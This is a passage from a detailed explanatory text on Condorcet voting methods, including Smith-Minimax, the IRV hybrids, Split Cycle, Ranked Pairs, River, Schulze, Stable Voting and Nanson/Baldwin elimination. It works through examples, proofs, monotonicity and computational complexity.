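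Smith-Minimax applies Minimax after removing everyone outside the Smith set, which in the 15-voter election of the previous section left a three-way tie. Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, gives an example with 100 voters that ends with a single winner:

| Voters | 19 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | cabd | dcab | bcad | dbca | abcd | dabc |

Candidate d loses to each of the others by 48 to 52. Among the others, a beats b by 67 to 33, b beats c by 64 to 36, and c beats a by 69 to 31. Minimax alone would elect d because its losses are the narrowest. Smith-Minimax removes d first and then elects c, which loses by 28, while b loses by 34 and a by 38.

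Smith-Minimax agrees with the smallest-loss rule in any three-candidate election without draws, and it elects b in the four-candidate cycle. But if a beat b by 13 instead of 3 in that cycle, the two methods would disagree. a and b would still have the most wins, and the smallest-loss rule would elect a, who loses to d by 11. Smith-Minimax would elect d, who loses two contests, but only by 1 and by 5. Which method is preferable depends on whether one bad loss is worse than two narrow ones.

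### Black's method

In a 1958 book, Duncan Black proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score. In the four-candidate cycle, b wins again, with margins that add up to 7, compared with 5 for d.

Unlike the methods described so far, Black's can elect someone outside the Smith set. These nine voters are enough to show it:

| Voters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
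|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | abcde | bcade | cabde | deabc | debca | decab |

Candidates a, b and c form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, each by 3. Each also beats d and e by 1, so the three make up the Smith set. All nine voters rank d above e. The margins of a, b and c each add up to 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 2, while d's add up to 9 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 6. This gives d 21 Borda points and the other three 19 each. Black's method therefore elects d, although d loses to a, b and c head to head.

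This result depends on e, whom everybody ranks directly below d. If e withdrew, d would lose to each remaining candidate, and the Borda count would produce a tie between a, b and c. Such examples need at least five candidates when there are no head-to-head draws. With four, a cycle leaves at most one candidate outside the Smith set, and that candidate is the Condorcet loser, whom the Borda count never elects.

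Young and Levenglick called Black's proposal "somewhat ad hoc" in 1978 because it joins two rules without asking what properties an election method should have. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, give what they believe is the first derivation of the method from axioms. They start from cases in which Borda and Condorcet agree. If two candidates are neighbors on every ballot, the one whom a majority prefers also has the higher Borda score. Their main axiom covers the cases closest to this, in which all the voters who place other candidates between the two rank the two in the same order. For each of the two, it adds the number of supporters to the number of candidates they place in between, and it ranks the two by these totals. This gives the Borda half of the method a justification that a supporter of majority rule can follow. However, e still affects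 d's score, because e adds to it in the same way.

In 1803 Pierre Daunou proposed a different fallback, which strikes out the Condorcet loser repeatedly until there is none, then elects the remaining candidate with the most first places. The Python voting library pref_voting includes it in the *Combined Methods* part of its documentation. With the nine voters above, the method strikes out e and then d, and returns a tie between the other three with 3 first places each. If no head-to-head contest is tied, it can elect somebody outside the Smith set only when there are at least six candidates, since three outsiders must form a cycle to avoid being struck out.

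### Instant runoff as the fallback

Five methods combine the head-to-head check with instant runoff. They usually elect the same candidate, and authors often group them as Condorcet-IRV or Condorcet-Hare hybrids, the latter named after Thomas Hare, who devised the transfer of votes from eliminated candidates. The definitions below follow pref_voting and Green-Armytage's *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*.

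- **Condorcet-IRV:** elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the instant runoff winner.
- **Smith-IRV:** remove everyone outside the Smith set, then use instant runoff on the rest.
- **Benham:** if some remaining candidate beats all the other remaining candidates, elect that candidate. Otherwise eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and check again.
- **Woodall:** run instant runoff with all the candidates, and elect the member of the Smith set who lasts longest in it.
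- **Tideman's alternative method:** remove everyone outside the Smith set, then eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places. Repeat both steps, working out the Smith set afresh each time, until one candidate remains.

With three candidates in a cycle, the five hybrids all eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and elect the winner of the contest between the other two. For example, if 2 of 11 voters rank the candidates abc, 4 rank them bca and 5 rank them cab, then a beats b by 7 to 4, b beats c by 6 to 5, and c beats a by 9 to 2. The hybrids eliminate a, which has only 2 first places, and elect b, which beats c. Copeland's method returns a three-way tie. Holliday's rule, Smith-Minimax and Black's method all elect c, whose only loss is by one vote.

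The head-to-head results alone make a weak case for b, which loses to a by 3 and beats c by only 1. The case has to rest on a's weak first-place support, which makes b's loss to a seem less important. Supporters of the hybrids mostly defend them on other grounds, especially their resistance to strategic voting. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2016), in *Statistical evaluation of voting rules*, compared 54 rules and found that instant runoff and the hybrids were the most resistant, apart from rules that let one voter decide.

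The hybrids can disagree once there are four candidates. In an example of Green-Armytage's, 6 voters rank dabc, 5 rank bcad and 4 rank cabd. Candidate d loses to all the others, and a, b and c form a cycle. Smith-IRV and Tideman's method remove d at the start, which gives d's 6 first places to a, and a wins. The Benham and Woodall methods keep d and eliminate a first because it has no first places, and b wins. Condorcet-IRV also elects b.

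### Which hybrids stay in the Smith set

Smith-IRV, Woodall's method and Tideman's method elect from the Smith set by construction. Benham's method also does, although its rule doesn't use the set. As long as a member of the Smith set remains, no outsider can beat everyone left. If only one member remains, that member beats all the others and wins immediately, so the method can never eliminate the last one.

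Condorcet-IRV can elect an outsider. It does so with these nine voters:

| Voters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | abcde | dbcae | dcabe | eabcd | ebcad | ecabd |

Candidates a, b and c again beat one another in a cycle, each by 6 to 3. Each also beats d by 5 to 4 and e by 6 to 3. But d has 4 first-place votes, e has 3, a has 2, and b and c have none. Instant runoff eliminates b and c, then a, and elects d over e.

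Like instant runoff, a hybrid can fail the loser criterion if it eliminates all the candidates tied for the fewest first places at once. In the 15-voter election, Condorcet-IRV and Benham would eliminate a, b and c together, since each has 3 first places, and elect d, the Condorcet loser. pref_voting's *Iterative Methods* page also describes a version that tries each possible elimination separately and returns every candidate who can win. A committee that uses Condorcet-IRV or Benham should eliminate one candidate at a time and settle ties by lot.

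The same documentation includes bottom-two-runoff IRV, which compares the two candidates with the fewest first-place votes and eliminates the one that loses head-to-head. A candidate outside the Smith set can never eliminate a member this way, so the method always elects from the set. With the 11 voters, it behaves differently from the other hybrids. The bottom two are a and b, a beats b, and c then beats a.

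### Why the margins are not enough

The first section gave two sets of ballots that produce exactly the same margins for the four-candidate cycle. One has 23 ballots. The recipe for the other, which starts from the single ballot abcd, produces these 33:

| Voters | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | dabc | cbda | bcad | acbd | dbac | abcd | bacd | cdab | dcab |

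With the 23 ballots, d has the fewest first places and goes out first. Among the other three, a beats both b and c, so Benham's method and Tideman's method both elect a. Instant runoff eliminates a next, and b wins by beating c. With the 33 ballots, a goes out first. Among the other three, b beats both c and d, so Benham's method and Tideman's method both elect b. Instant runoff eliminates b next, and c wins by beating d.

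| Method | 23 ballots | 33 ballots | 11 ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | a and b | a and b | a, b and c |
| Most wins, then smallest loss | b | b | c |
| Smith-Minimax | b | b | c |
| Black | b | b | c |
| Condorcet-IRV, Smith-IRV, Woodall | b | c | b |
| Benham, Tideman's alternative | a | b | b |

The same thing can happen with three candidates. Adding three abc ballots and three cba ballots to the 11-voter election leaves every head-to-head margin unchanged, because each abc ballot cancels a cba ballot. But a now has 5 first places, b has 4 and c has 8, so the hybrids eliminate b instead of a, and c wins. This violates Donald Saari's principle of Neutral Reversal, under which adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings should not change the result. How persuasive the principle is depends on whether one thinks first places carry information that is missing from the head-to-head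 results.

With a margin-based method, each polling place can count its own ballots and report one total for each side of every head-to-head contest (12 numbers for four candidates), which election officials then add up. First-place counts after an elimination depend on who has been eliminated, which nobody knows until all the returns are in. Officials must therefore bring the ballots (or electronic records of them) together or go back to the polling places after each round. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet-IRV hybrid methods*, the hybrids with the simplest rules are generally the hardest to count. It ranks bottom-two-runoff IRV and Benham as having the simplest rules and Tideman's method the most complex.

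### Monotonicity

A method is monotonic if ranking a winner higher on some ballots, with no other change, can never make that winner lose. Copeland's method is monotonic because raising x on a ballot changes only x's own contests, and only in x's favor, so x cannot lose any wins and no rival can gain one. Similar reasoning shows that Holliday's rule, Smith-Minimax and Black's method are monotonic, since raising x cannot make x's losses larger, lower x's Borda score or push x out of the Smith set.

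Instant runoff is not monotonic, and the hybrids inherit this flaw. In an example adapted from Green-Armytage, 23 voters rank three candidates, with 7 ranking them abc, 8 bca, 6 cab and 2 cba. These rankings produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Candidate a has the fewest first places, 7 against 8 each for b and c, so the hybrids eliminate a, and b beats c by 15 to 8. If the two cba voters move b up to first place, c drops to 6 first places and is eliminated instead, and a beats b by 13 to 10. The extra support makes b lose to a, the candidate those two voters like least. The smallest-loss rule elects b in both cases.

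The failure arises because raising the winner can take first places away from a rival whom the winner would have beaten in the last round. The 2022 special election for Alaska's U.S. House seat is an example. Mary Peltola won the instant runoff after Nick Begich was eliminated with 53,810 first places, against 58,973 for Sarah Palin. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, point out that if 5,164 Palin voters had put Peltola first, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have beaten Peltola. This holds if the 5,164 come from the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin; Begich then wins by 87,859 to 84,615.

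No hybrid would have failed monotonicity in Alaska, because Begich was the Condorcet winner and would have won either way. The hybrids can fail it only if there is no Condorcet winner before the change and none after it. A Condorcet winner who gains support is still the Condorcet winner. Raising x cannot make a rival the Condorcet winner, because a rival who beats everyone afterwards must have beaten everyone before.

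Hyman and colleagues, two of whom work for FairVote, a group that campaigns for instant runoff, defend non-monotonic results as a consequence of a different idea of majority rule. Under instant runoff, supporters of an eliminated candidate help choose between the leading ones, while supporters of a leading candidate have no say in which of that candidate's rivals survives. They compare this to a party primary, which shuts out the other party's voters. If a candidate who would have been eliminated gains enough support to become a leading one, that candidate's supporters lose their say, and the result can change in a way that looks perverse. This argument is less help to the hybrids, because they first count every voter in every head-to-head contest, so Peltola's voters have already helped choose between Begich and Palin.

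## Methods that break cycles by discarding the weakest victories

The Condorcet-IRV hybrids settle a cycle by counting first places. Another family of methods uses only the margins of victory and settles a cycle by ignoring its smallest victories. This family includes Ranked Pairs, the Schulze method, and three newer methods: Split Cycle, River and Stable Voting.

The cycle in the Govan election shows the idea. Dornan beat Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Suppose there had been a single seat, Dornan had won it, and Hunter's supporters had objected that a majority preferred Hunter. Dornan's supporters could have replied that larger majorities preferred Flanagan to Hunter and Dornan to Flanagan, so the objectors' own reasoning led back to Dornan. Hunter and Flanagan had no such reply, because the only chain of victories from either of them back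 to the candidate who beat them included Hunter's 21-vote win over Dornan, which was smaller than either candidate's loss. All five methods elect Dornan, whereas Holliday and Pacuit report that instant runoff elects Hunter on the same ballots.

As the first section described, a candidate is in the Smith set if some chain of victories leads from them back to each rival who beats them. Here a chain's strength, which is the smallest margin in it, also matters. Döring and colleagues call a candidate x immune if, for every rival y who beats x, some chain from x to y is at least as strong as y's victory over x.

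If a majority is reason enough to remove the winner, a chain gives as good a reason to keep going until the winner is back. It does not prove the objectors wrong about their majority, and different voters make up each majority in the chain. Young's defense of Minimax is similar, but its replacements need not lead back to the original winner. In the 15-voter election, that defense protects d, who beats nobody. No chain runs from d to anyone, so d is not immune, and for the same reason a Condorcet loser never is.

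### Split Cycle

Split Cycle elects every immune candidate. Holliday and Pacuit introduced it in 2020, and they acknowledge in *Split Cycle* that Jobst Heitzig, who also devised River, had described nearly the same set of winners on a mailing list in 2004. The method takes four steps:

1. Find every cycle of head-to-head victories.
2. In each cycle, mark the victory with the smallest margin, or all of them if several tie for smallest.
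3. After checking every cycle, discard the marked victories.
4. Elect everyone who has no loss left.

These steps elect exactly the immune candidates. If y beats x, and a chain at least as strong as that victory runs from x to y, the chain and the victory form a cycle in which y's victory over x is the smallest. Conversely, if y's victory over x is the smallest in some cycle, the rest of that cycle is a chain from x to y that is at least as strong.

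The four-candidate election from the first section contains three cycles, listed here with their margins:

- d beats a, a beats c, c beats d (11, 7, 5). The smallest victory is c's over d.
- d beats a, a beats b, b beats d (11, 3, 1). The smallest is b's over d.
- a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats a (3, 9, 5, 11). The smallest is a's over b.

The remaining victories are d over a, b over c, and a over c. Candidates b and d have no losses left, so Split Cycle elects both. The timing in step 3 affects the result. If a counter discarded c's victory over d as soon as the first cycle came up, the third cycle would no longer exist, a's victory over b would survive, and d would win alone.

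**Split Cycle always elects at least one candidate.** If every candidate still had a loss after step 3, we could start from any candidate, move to someone with a surviving victory over them, and keep repeating this. Since the number of candidates is finite, we would eventually return to one already visited, and the surviving victories between the two visits would form a cycle. But step 2 marked the smallest victory in every cycle, so step 3 would have removed at least one of them.

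When several candidates remain, Holliday and Pacuit suggest a lottery or a runoff. A runoff on the same ballots would elect b here, since b beats d by one vote. The other four methods all choose from Split Cycle's winners, and each elects only one candidate when no two margins are equal.

### Ranked Pairs and River

Both methods go through the victories from largest to smallest and keep some of them. Ranked Pairs works as follows:

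1. List the victories in order of margin, largest first.
2. Go down the list, keeping each victory unless it would complete a cycle with victories already kept.
3. Elect the candidate who has no loss among the kept victories.

River adds one condition to step 2: it also skips a victory over anyone who already has a kept loss. In the four-candidate cycle, the two methods proceed like this:

| Victory | Margin | Ranked Pairs | River |
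|---|---|---|---|
| d over a | 11 | Keep | Keep |
| b over c | 9 | Keep | Keep |
| a over c | 7 | Keep | Skip: c has already lost to b |
| c over d | 5 | Skip: cycle d, a, c | Keep |
| a over b | 3 | Keep | Skip: cycle b, c, d, a |
| b over d | 1 | Skip: cycle d, a, b | Skip: d has already lost to c |
| **Winner** | | **d** | **b** |

Ranked Pairs and River first differ at the third victory, a's over c. Ranked Pairs keeps it, but River skips it because c is already out of the running and a second loss seems to add nothing. With a's victory over c in place, c's victory over d would complete a cycle, so Ranked Pairs skips the only large victory over d. River has no such cycle, so it keeps c's victory over d, and d is out.

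If no contest is a draw, both methods always leave exactly one candidate without a kept loss. There is at least one because the kept victories contain no cycle. If there were two, one would have beaten the other, and the method would have skipped that victory. But either method skips a victory only if the loser already has a kept loss or a chain of kept victories runs from the loser to the winner, which gives the winner a kept loss, so the two could not both be without one.

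### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze proposed this method in 1997 and presents it as a slight modification of Minimax. It compares candidates by the chains between them, and a direct victory counts as a chain of one:

1. For every two candidates x and y, find the strength of the strongest chain from x to y and of the strongest chain from y to x.
2. Place x ahead of y if the chain from x to y is the stronger of the two.
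3. Elect everyone whom nobody is ahead of.

The strengths for the four-candidate cycle are below, with each entry giving the strongest chain from the row candidate to the column candidate.

| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 9 | 5 |
| **c** | 5 | 3 | – | 5 |
| **d** | 11 | 3 | 7 | – |

Candidate b is ahead of a by 5 to 3, of c by 9 to 3 and of d by 5 to 3, so b wins. The full order is b, d, a, c.

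One pass per candidate over a table of direct victories is enough to find the strongest chains. The table starts with 0 wherever the row candidate lost. Each pass takes one candidate as a possible intermediate stop and raises an entry whenever going through that candidate gives a stronger chain. For instance, b beats d directly by only 1, but the chain through c has victories of 9 and 5, so the entry rises to 5.

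The order in step 2 cannot contain a cycle. Suppose x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, but x is not ahead of z. Let s be the strength of the weaker of the strongest chains from x to y and from y to z. Joining these two chains gives a chain from x to z of strength s, so the strongest chain from z to x must also have strength at least s. If s is the strength from x to y, then y can reach x through z with strength at least s, so x is not ahead of y. If s is the strength from y to z, then z can reach y through x with strength at least s, so y is not ahead of z. Both cases contradict the assumption, so x must be ahead of z, and some candidate always comes first.

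This method is the most widely used of the five. By Schulze's count in October 2026, more than 200 organizations with over 4 million members in total use it. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003, the Spanish town of Silla in 2016 for referendums, and ICANN, which manages internet domain names, in 2017 for board elections.

### Stable Voting

Holliday and Pacuit built Stable Voting around a property of Condorcet winners. Someone who would win without b in the race, and who beats b, should still win with b in it, unless another candidate has the same kind of claim. They first define a simpler version, Simple Stable Voting:

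1. If there is only one candidate, elect that candidate.
2. Otherwise list every pair "x against y" in order of the margin of x over y, from the largest positive margin to the largest negative one. Each contest appears twice, once from each side.
3. Go down the list to the first pair in which x would win, by these same rules, if y were not on any ballot. Elect x.

Stable Voting adds a check to step 3. It skips a pair if Split Cycle would keep y's victory over x.

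Step 3 uses the whole procedure again, so an election with four candidates requires the results of several elections with three. Those are easy to work out if there are no draws. In that case, Stable Voting, like most Condorcet methods, elects the Condorcet winner or, if there isn't one, the candidate with the smallest loss.

| Pair | Margin | Winner without the second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| d against a | 11 | b, who beats c and d |
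| b against c | 9 | d, whose loss is 1 |
| a against c | 7 | d, as above |
| c against d | 5 | a, who beats b and c |
| a against b | 3 | d, whose loss is 5 |
| b against d | 1 | a, as above |
| d against b | −1 | **d**, as above |

The first six pairs fail, so no candidate both beats a rival and would win if that rival were removed. The seventh pair succeeds, and d wins. Stable Voting's extra check doesn't change the result, because d beats a by 11 and a beats b by 3, and both margins are larger than d's one-vote loss to b.

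The negative margins are essential. Döring and colleagues' summary of the rule lists only pairs in which x beats or draws with y. Taken literally, that version elects nobody here or in any three-candidate cycle.

*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) uses a shorter calculation. Removing a given candidate leaves only one winner, so only one pair per removed candidate can succeed. Without a, b wins, with a margin of −3 over a. Without b, d wins, with a margin of −1 over b. Without c, d wins, with a margin of −5 over c. Without d, a wins, with a margin of −11 over d. The largest of these margins is −1, so d wins the full election.

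When no two margins are equal, Simple Stable Voting can elect someone whom Split Cycle would not, but only with at least seven candidates. This was an open question for a while because extensive computer searches had found no example. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* that Simple Stable Voting and Stable Voting always agree with up to six candidates and no equal margins. They also translated the question into a logic problem, and a solver took 73 seconds on a laptop to find a seven-candidate election in which the two methods differ. Organizers of elections with up to six candidates can therefore explain Simple Stable Voting to voters and run Stable Voting, which is usually faster to compute, as long as no margins are equal.

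### Why all five elect from the Smith set

A candidate outside the Smith set loses to every member and, as the first section noted, has no chain of victories back to any of them. Such a candidate is not immune, so every immune candidate is in the Smith set. Split Cycle elects only immune candidates by definition. The other four do too, each for its own reason:

- **Schulze.** If x cannot answer a loss to y, then y's direct victory is stronger than any chain from x to y. That puts y ahead of x, so x does not win.
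- **Ranked Pairs and River.** The winner has no kept loss, so the method skipped every victory over the winner. River cannot have done so because the winner already had a loss. Each skipped victory must therefore have completed a cycle with kept victories, which came earlier in the list and so were at least as large. The rest of that cycle is the chain the winner needs.
- **Stable Voting.** Suppose x wins because of the pair "x against y". The check ensures that x can answer any loss to y. In the election without y, x was also a winner, and the same argument applies there, with one candidate fewer each time. Putting y back leaves those chains in place.

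All five methods therefore meet both the Condorcet winner criterion and the Condorcet loser criterion.

### The case for b and the case for d

Both b and d are immune in the four-candidate cycle, meaning each has an answer to every loss, so any method that elects only one of them excludes an immune candidate.

Candidate b lost one contest, to a by 3 votes, while d lost two, by 5 and by 1. Minimax, the smallest-loss rule, Black's method, Schulze and River all elect b. Ranked Pairs elects d because it gives larger victories priority. It keeps d's victory over a and a's victory over c, so it discards c's smaller victory over d, which would complete a cycle. This breaks the chain of victories from b to c to d to a, which b needed to offset its loss to a. A supporter of b can object that a 3-vote loss then eliminates b, although every victory in that chain was by at least 5 votes.

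Schulze's method is open to the opposite complaint. Suppose, as in the previous section, that one bdac voter moves d above b, so that d beats b by one vote. Schulze still elects b and places b ahead of d, because b reaches d through c with strength 5, while d reaches b through a with strength only 3. River also elects b. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit object to letting one candidate knock out another without having beaten them, since the loser's supporters would find that hard to accept. Their Split Cycle method never does this, but here it leaves b and d tied.

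### Monotonicity

All five methods except Stable Voting are monotonic. Split Cycle and Schulze are monotonic because raising x on some ballots can only enlarge x's victories and shrink x's losses. A chain from x to a rival involves x only in its first link, so it cannot become weaker, and a chain from a rival to x involves x only in its last link, so it cannot become stronger. If x had a chain strong enough to offset a loss, it still does. Ranked Pairs and River are monotonic provided that raising x does not change how they order equal margins to x's disadvantage.

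Stable Voting can make a candidate lose by gaining support, because it depends on the results of smaller elections, and the added support can change which rival wins one of them. Suppose that, among three of the candidates, a beats b by 5, b beats c by 7, and c beats a by 11. Candidate b has the smallest loss and wins this smaller election. If two voters who rank b just above a reverse the two, a's victory over b grows to 9. Now c has the smallest loss and wins instead. If a was winning a larger election that includes these three, and winning the smaller election helps c more than it helped b, then c can overtake a.

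Failures of this kind are rare. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with six candidates and up to 51 voters, in which every ranking was equally likely, and looked for elections where one voter's change would produce a failure. Stable Voting had some, but the share was much smaller than for instant runoff or Smith-IRV. For all three methods, the chance that a single voter can cause a failure approaches zero as the electorate grows. The more serious problem for an election officer may be that a losing candidate could point to such a failure and nobody could explain it briefly.

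### How often they leave a tie

When no two margins are equal, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, River and Stable Voting always elect one candidate. Split Cycle can elect several, but never everyone, and with three or more candidates at least two must lose. The largest victory in the election cannot be the smallest in any cycle, so it is never discarded, and its loser, B, cannot win. The largest victory over anyone other than B is never discarded either. Any cycle containing it has at least two other victories, and only one of them can be over B, so at least one is smaller.

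With three candidates, Split Cycle thus elects one, and with four it elects at most two. *Split Cycle* gives estimates for very large electorates in which every ranking is equally likely:

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split Cycle, average number of winners | 1 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| Copeland, average number of winners | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.25 |

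Ties like the one between b and d therefore occur in about 1% of four-candidate elections of this kind. Random rankings also produce more cycles than real voters do. Split Cycle is much more decisive than Copeland with few candidates, but less decisive with 20 or more.

Split Cycle is the only one of the five methods that guarantees extra first-place support never hurts a winner, but it leaves some ties. Holliday and Pacuit argue that the others often reach a single winner by excluding a candidate who has a good claim to stay.

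In a committee, equal margins cause ties more often. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations with up to about 5,000 voters, Stable Voting tied much less often than the other methods they tested, including Schulze. Its ties also became rarer as they added candidates, while those of many other methods became more common. In one of their examples, candidates A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, each by 1. All three also beat D, A by 3 and the others by 1. Split Cycle and Schulze leave A, B and C tied. Stable Voting starts with the largest margin, A's over D, and elects A alone because A is among the winners when D is removed. It is debatable whether a larger victory over a hopeless candidate should decide the election, but the alternative may be a random tiebreak.

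### Explaining and checking the result

The writer William Poundstone, quoted by Holliday, joked that once advocates of Condorcet methods start explaining cycles, "Non-Ph.D.s run screaming for the exits." These five methods are the most likely to put off non-specialists, though some are easier to explain than others.

River's result is the easiest to check. Every candidate except the winner has exactly one kept loss, so the kept victories form a tree with the winner at the top. In the four-candidate cycle, the tree is a single line: b beats c by 9, c beats d by 5, and d beats a by 11. If a's supporters object that a beat b by 3, the reply is that every victory on the line from b to a has a larger margin. There is always only one path from the winner to each other candidate, and every victory on it is at least as strong as any victory that candidate has over the winner.

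Ranked Pairs also produces a diagram that contains the answers, but it can keep nearly every victory in the election. Döring and colleagues compare the two methods using the 2004 season of baseball's American League, treating its 14 teams as candidates and their records against each other as margins. Three teams lost to 9, 12 and 13 others. Ranked Pairs keeps all 34 of those losses, while River keeps three. River's diagram has 13 victories, one over each team except the winner. River needed three tiebreaking decisions and Ranked Pairs needed one, but none of them affected who won.

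With six or more candidates, finding every cycle by hand for Split Cycle is slow and easy to get wrong. It is quicker to go through each candidate's losses and look for a chain of victories that cancels each one. The Schulze table takes more arithmetic, but the steps are routine and anyone can repeat them from the published margins. Neither the table nor Stable Voting's list of pairs directly shows the chains that cancel the winner's losses, although these chains always exist.

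Stable Voting has the shortest definition that a voter might accept, since "would win without b and beats b" is a familiar kind of argument, but its results are the hardest to anticipate. Dickey and colleagues give a 15-candidate election in which the Simple Stable Voting winner beats only one other candidate, while a candidate who beats ten of the other fourteen loses the election. Nobody could predict this from the table of results, and checking it by hand would involve thousands of smaller elections.

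### Computing the winner

Computing time doesn't matter for most elections. Finding the strongest chains for Split Cycle or Schulze takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of candidates, or about 8,000 for 20 candidates. In *Conquering the Multiverse*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Malanowski (2024) reduced the growth of River's computing time from the fourth power of the number of candidates to little more than the square.

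Stable Voting is harder to compute. The obvious approach finds the winner for every possible subset of candidates, about a million subsets for 20 candidates and a billion for 30. Holliday and Pacuit's program comfortably handled 20 candidates, or more if only 20 were in the Smith set and no margins were equal. Dickey and colleagues put the present limit at around 25 to 30 candidates.

They also proved in July 2026 that finding the winner under either version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. A fundamentally better approach is therefore unlikely to exist, because a fast general procedure would also solve all of those problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

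The proof turns a logical formula into an election. Two sides take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. Each variable becomes a pair of candidates, and removing one of the pair represents choosing a value. Dickey and colleagues arrange the margins so that one candidate wins if the formula is true and another wins if it is false. Anyone who could always find the winner quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether such formulas are true. The result concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows, so it doesn't prevent finding the winner quickly in an election with only eight candidates.

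### When margins are equal

Equal margins are hard to avoid in small electorates. If a committee of 20 people ranks eight candidates without ties, there are 28 head-to-head contests but only 11 possible margins (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20). Ranked Pairs and River process victories in order of strength, so they need a rule for ordering equal victories, and that order can determine the winner. Split Cycle and Schulze need no such rule because they only compare strengths.

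Suppose c beats a by 7, a beats b by 5, and b beats c by 5. Both methods first keep c's victory over a. If a's victory over b comes next, they keep it, skip b's victory over c because it would complete the cycle, and elect c. If b's victory over c comes next instead, they keep it, skip a's victory over b, and elect b.

Any fixed way of ordering equal victories favors some candidates or voters over others. An order based on a list of the candidates favors those near the top, and one based on the first voter's ballot gives that voter extra influence. A random order treats everyone alike, but two counts of the same ballots can then elect different people.

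One alternative is to elect everyone who would win under at least one order, which voting theorists call parallel-universe tiebreaking. In the example above, it elects b and c, who also have the smallest losses. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since ten equal victories have over 3.6 million orders. For Ranked Pairs, Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given candidate is such a winner is NP-complete, so nobody knows a procedure that is fast in every case. Any order will produce one such winner, but proving that there are no others may be hard. Holliday and Pacuit left Ranked Pairs out of their simulation of ties for this reason.

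River's extra condition removes this difficulty, even though its rules are otherwise very similar. Malanowski showed that for each candidate, one can construct a single order under which that candidate wins if it wins under at least one order, so one count per candidate is enough. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, then covered every order in one pass. Their algorithm goes down the list of victories and keeps each one that River might keep under some order. It also records whether a candidate is certain to have a kept loss or whether that depends on the order.

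In one example from Döring and colleagues, three candidates beat y by 10, the largest margin in the election. River will keep one of those victories, whatever order it considers them in, so y cannot win and their algorithm can ignore every smaller victory over y. This shortcut doesn't work for Ranked Pairs, which may keep further victories over y that affect which later victories complete a cycle. For each winner, the algorithm also leads to an order of the equal victories under which that candidate wins, so a committee member who doubts the result can check it by running River by hand with that order.

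## Methods that eliminate by Borda score or search for the best ranking

Ranked Pairs, Schulze and the related methods settle a cycle by comparing individual victories, while the methods of Nanson, Baldwin and Kemeny add margins together. These last three need only the table of margins, and all meet both criteria.

### Nanson's and Baldwin's methods

The Borda count can miss a Condorcet winner, but it never gives one a below-average score. Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, built a method on this fact in 1882:

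1. Add up each candidate's margins over the other remaining candidates.
2. Drop everyone whose total is negative, which means a below-average Borda score.
3. Repeat until one candidate remains, or until all the totals are zero and the remaining candidates tie.

Baldwin's method, from 1926, drops only the candidate with the lowest total in each round.

In the four-candidate cycle, the totals are −1 for a, 7 for b, −11 for c and 5 for d. Nanson's method drops a and c together, and b then beats d by one vote. Baldwin's method first drops only c, which changes the totals to −8 for a, −2 for b and 10 for d. It then drops a, and b again beats d. Candidate d had the highest total in the second round only because of its 11-vote win over a, which stopped counting once a was eliminated.

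Nanson's and Baldwin's methods recount the Borda scores after each round, while Black's method uses the Borda count once. In the nine-voter election where Black's method elected d from outside the Smith set, Nanson's and Baldwin's methods both drop e first, which lowers d's total from 6 to −3 and leaves a, b and c with 1 each. They then drop d, and these three tie.

Neither method requires officials to re-examine the ballots, because they can cross out each dropped candidate's row and column in the table of margins. Counting by hand in rounds takes more work. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) reports that the University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have both used methods of this kind, but that Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was too complicated.

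### Why the winner is always in the Smith set

Suppose at least one member of the Smith set and at least one outsider remain. In the sum of the remaining members' totals, the margins between members cancel, since each appears once as a positive number and once as a negative one. That leaves the members' margins over the outsiders, which are all positive because every member beats every outsider. The sum is therefore positive, so at least one member has a positive total.

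A candidate with a positive total is neither below average nor lowest, so that member survives the round. The same argument applies to every later round, so the Smith set can never lose its last member while an outsider remains. The count also cannot end in a tie that includes an outsider, because every total would have to be zero. The argument still works if Baldwin's method drops several candidates tied for last at once. The same shortcut can make instant runoff elect a Condorcet loser.

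Goto and Nakada prove more generally that a method that eliminates by Borda score always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never eliminates a candidate with an above-average score. They also cite a 1973 theorem by John Smith that no other way of assigning points to ranking positions gives this guarantee when used for elimination.

### Candidates with exactly the average score

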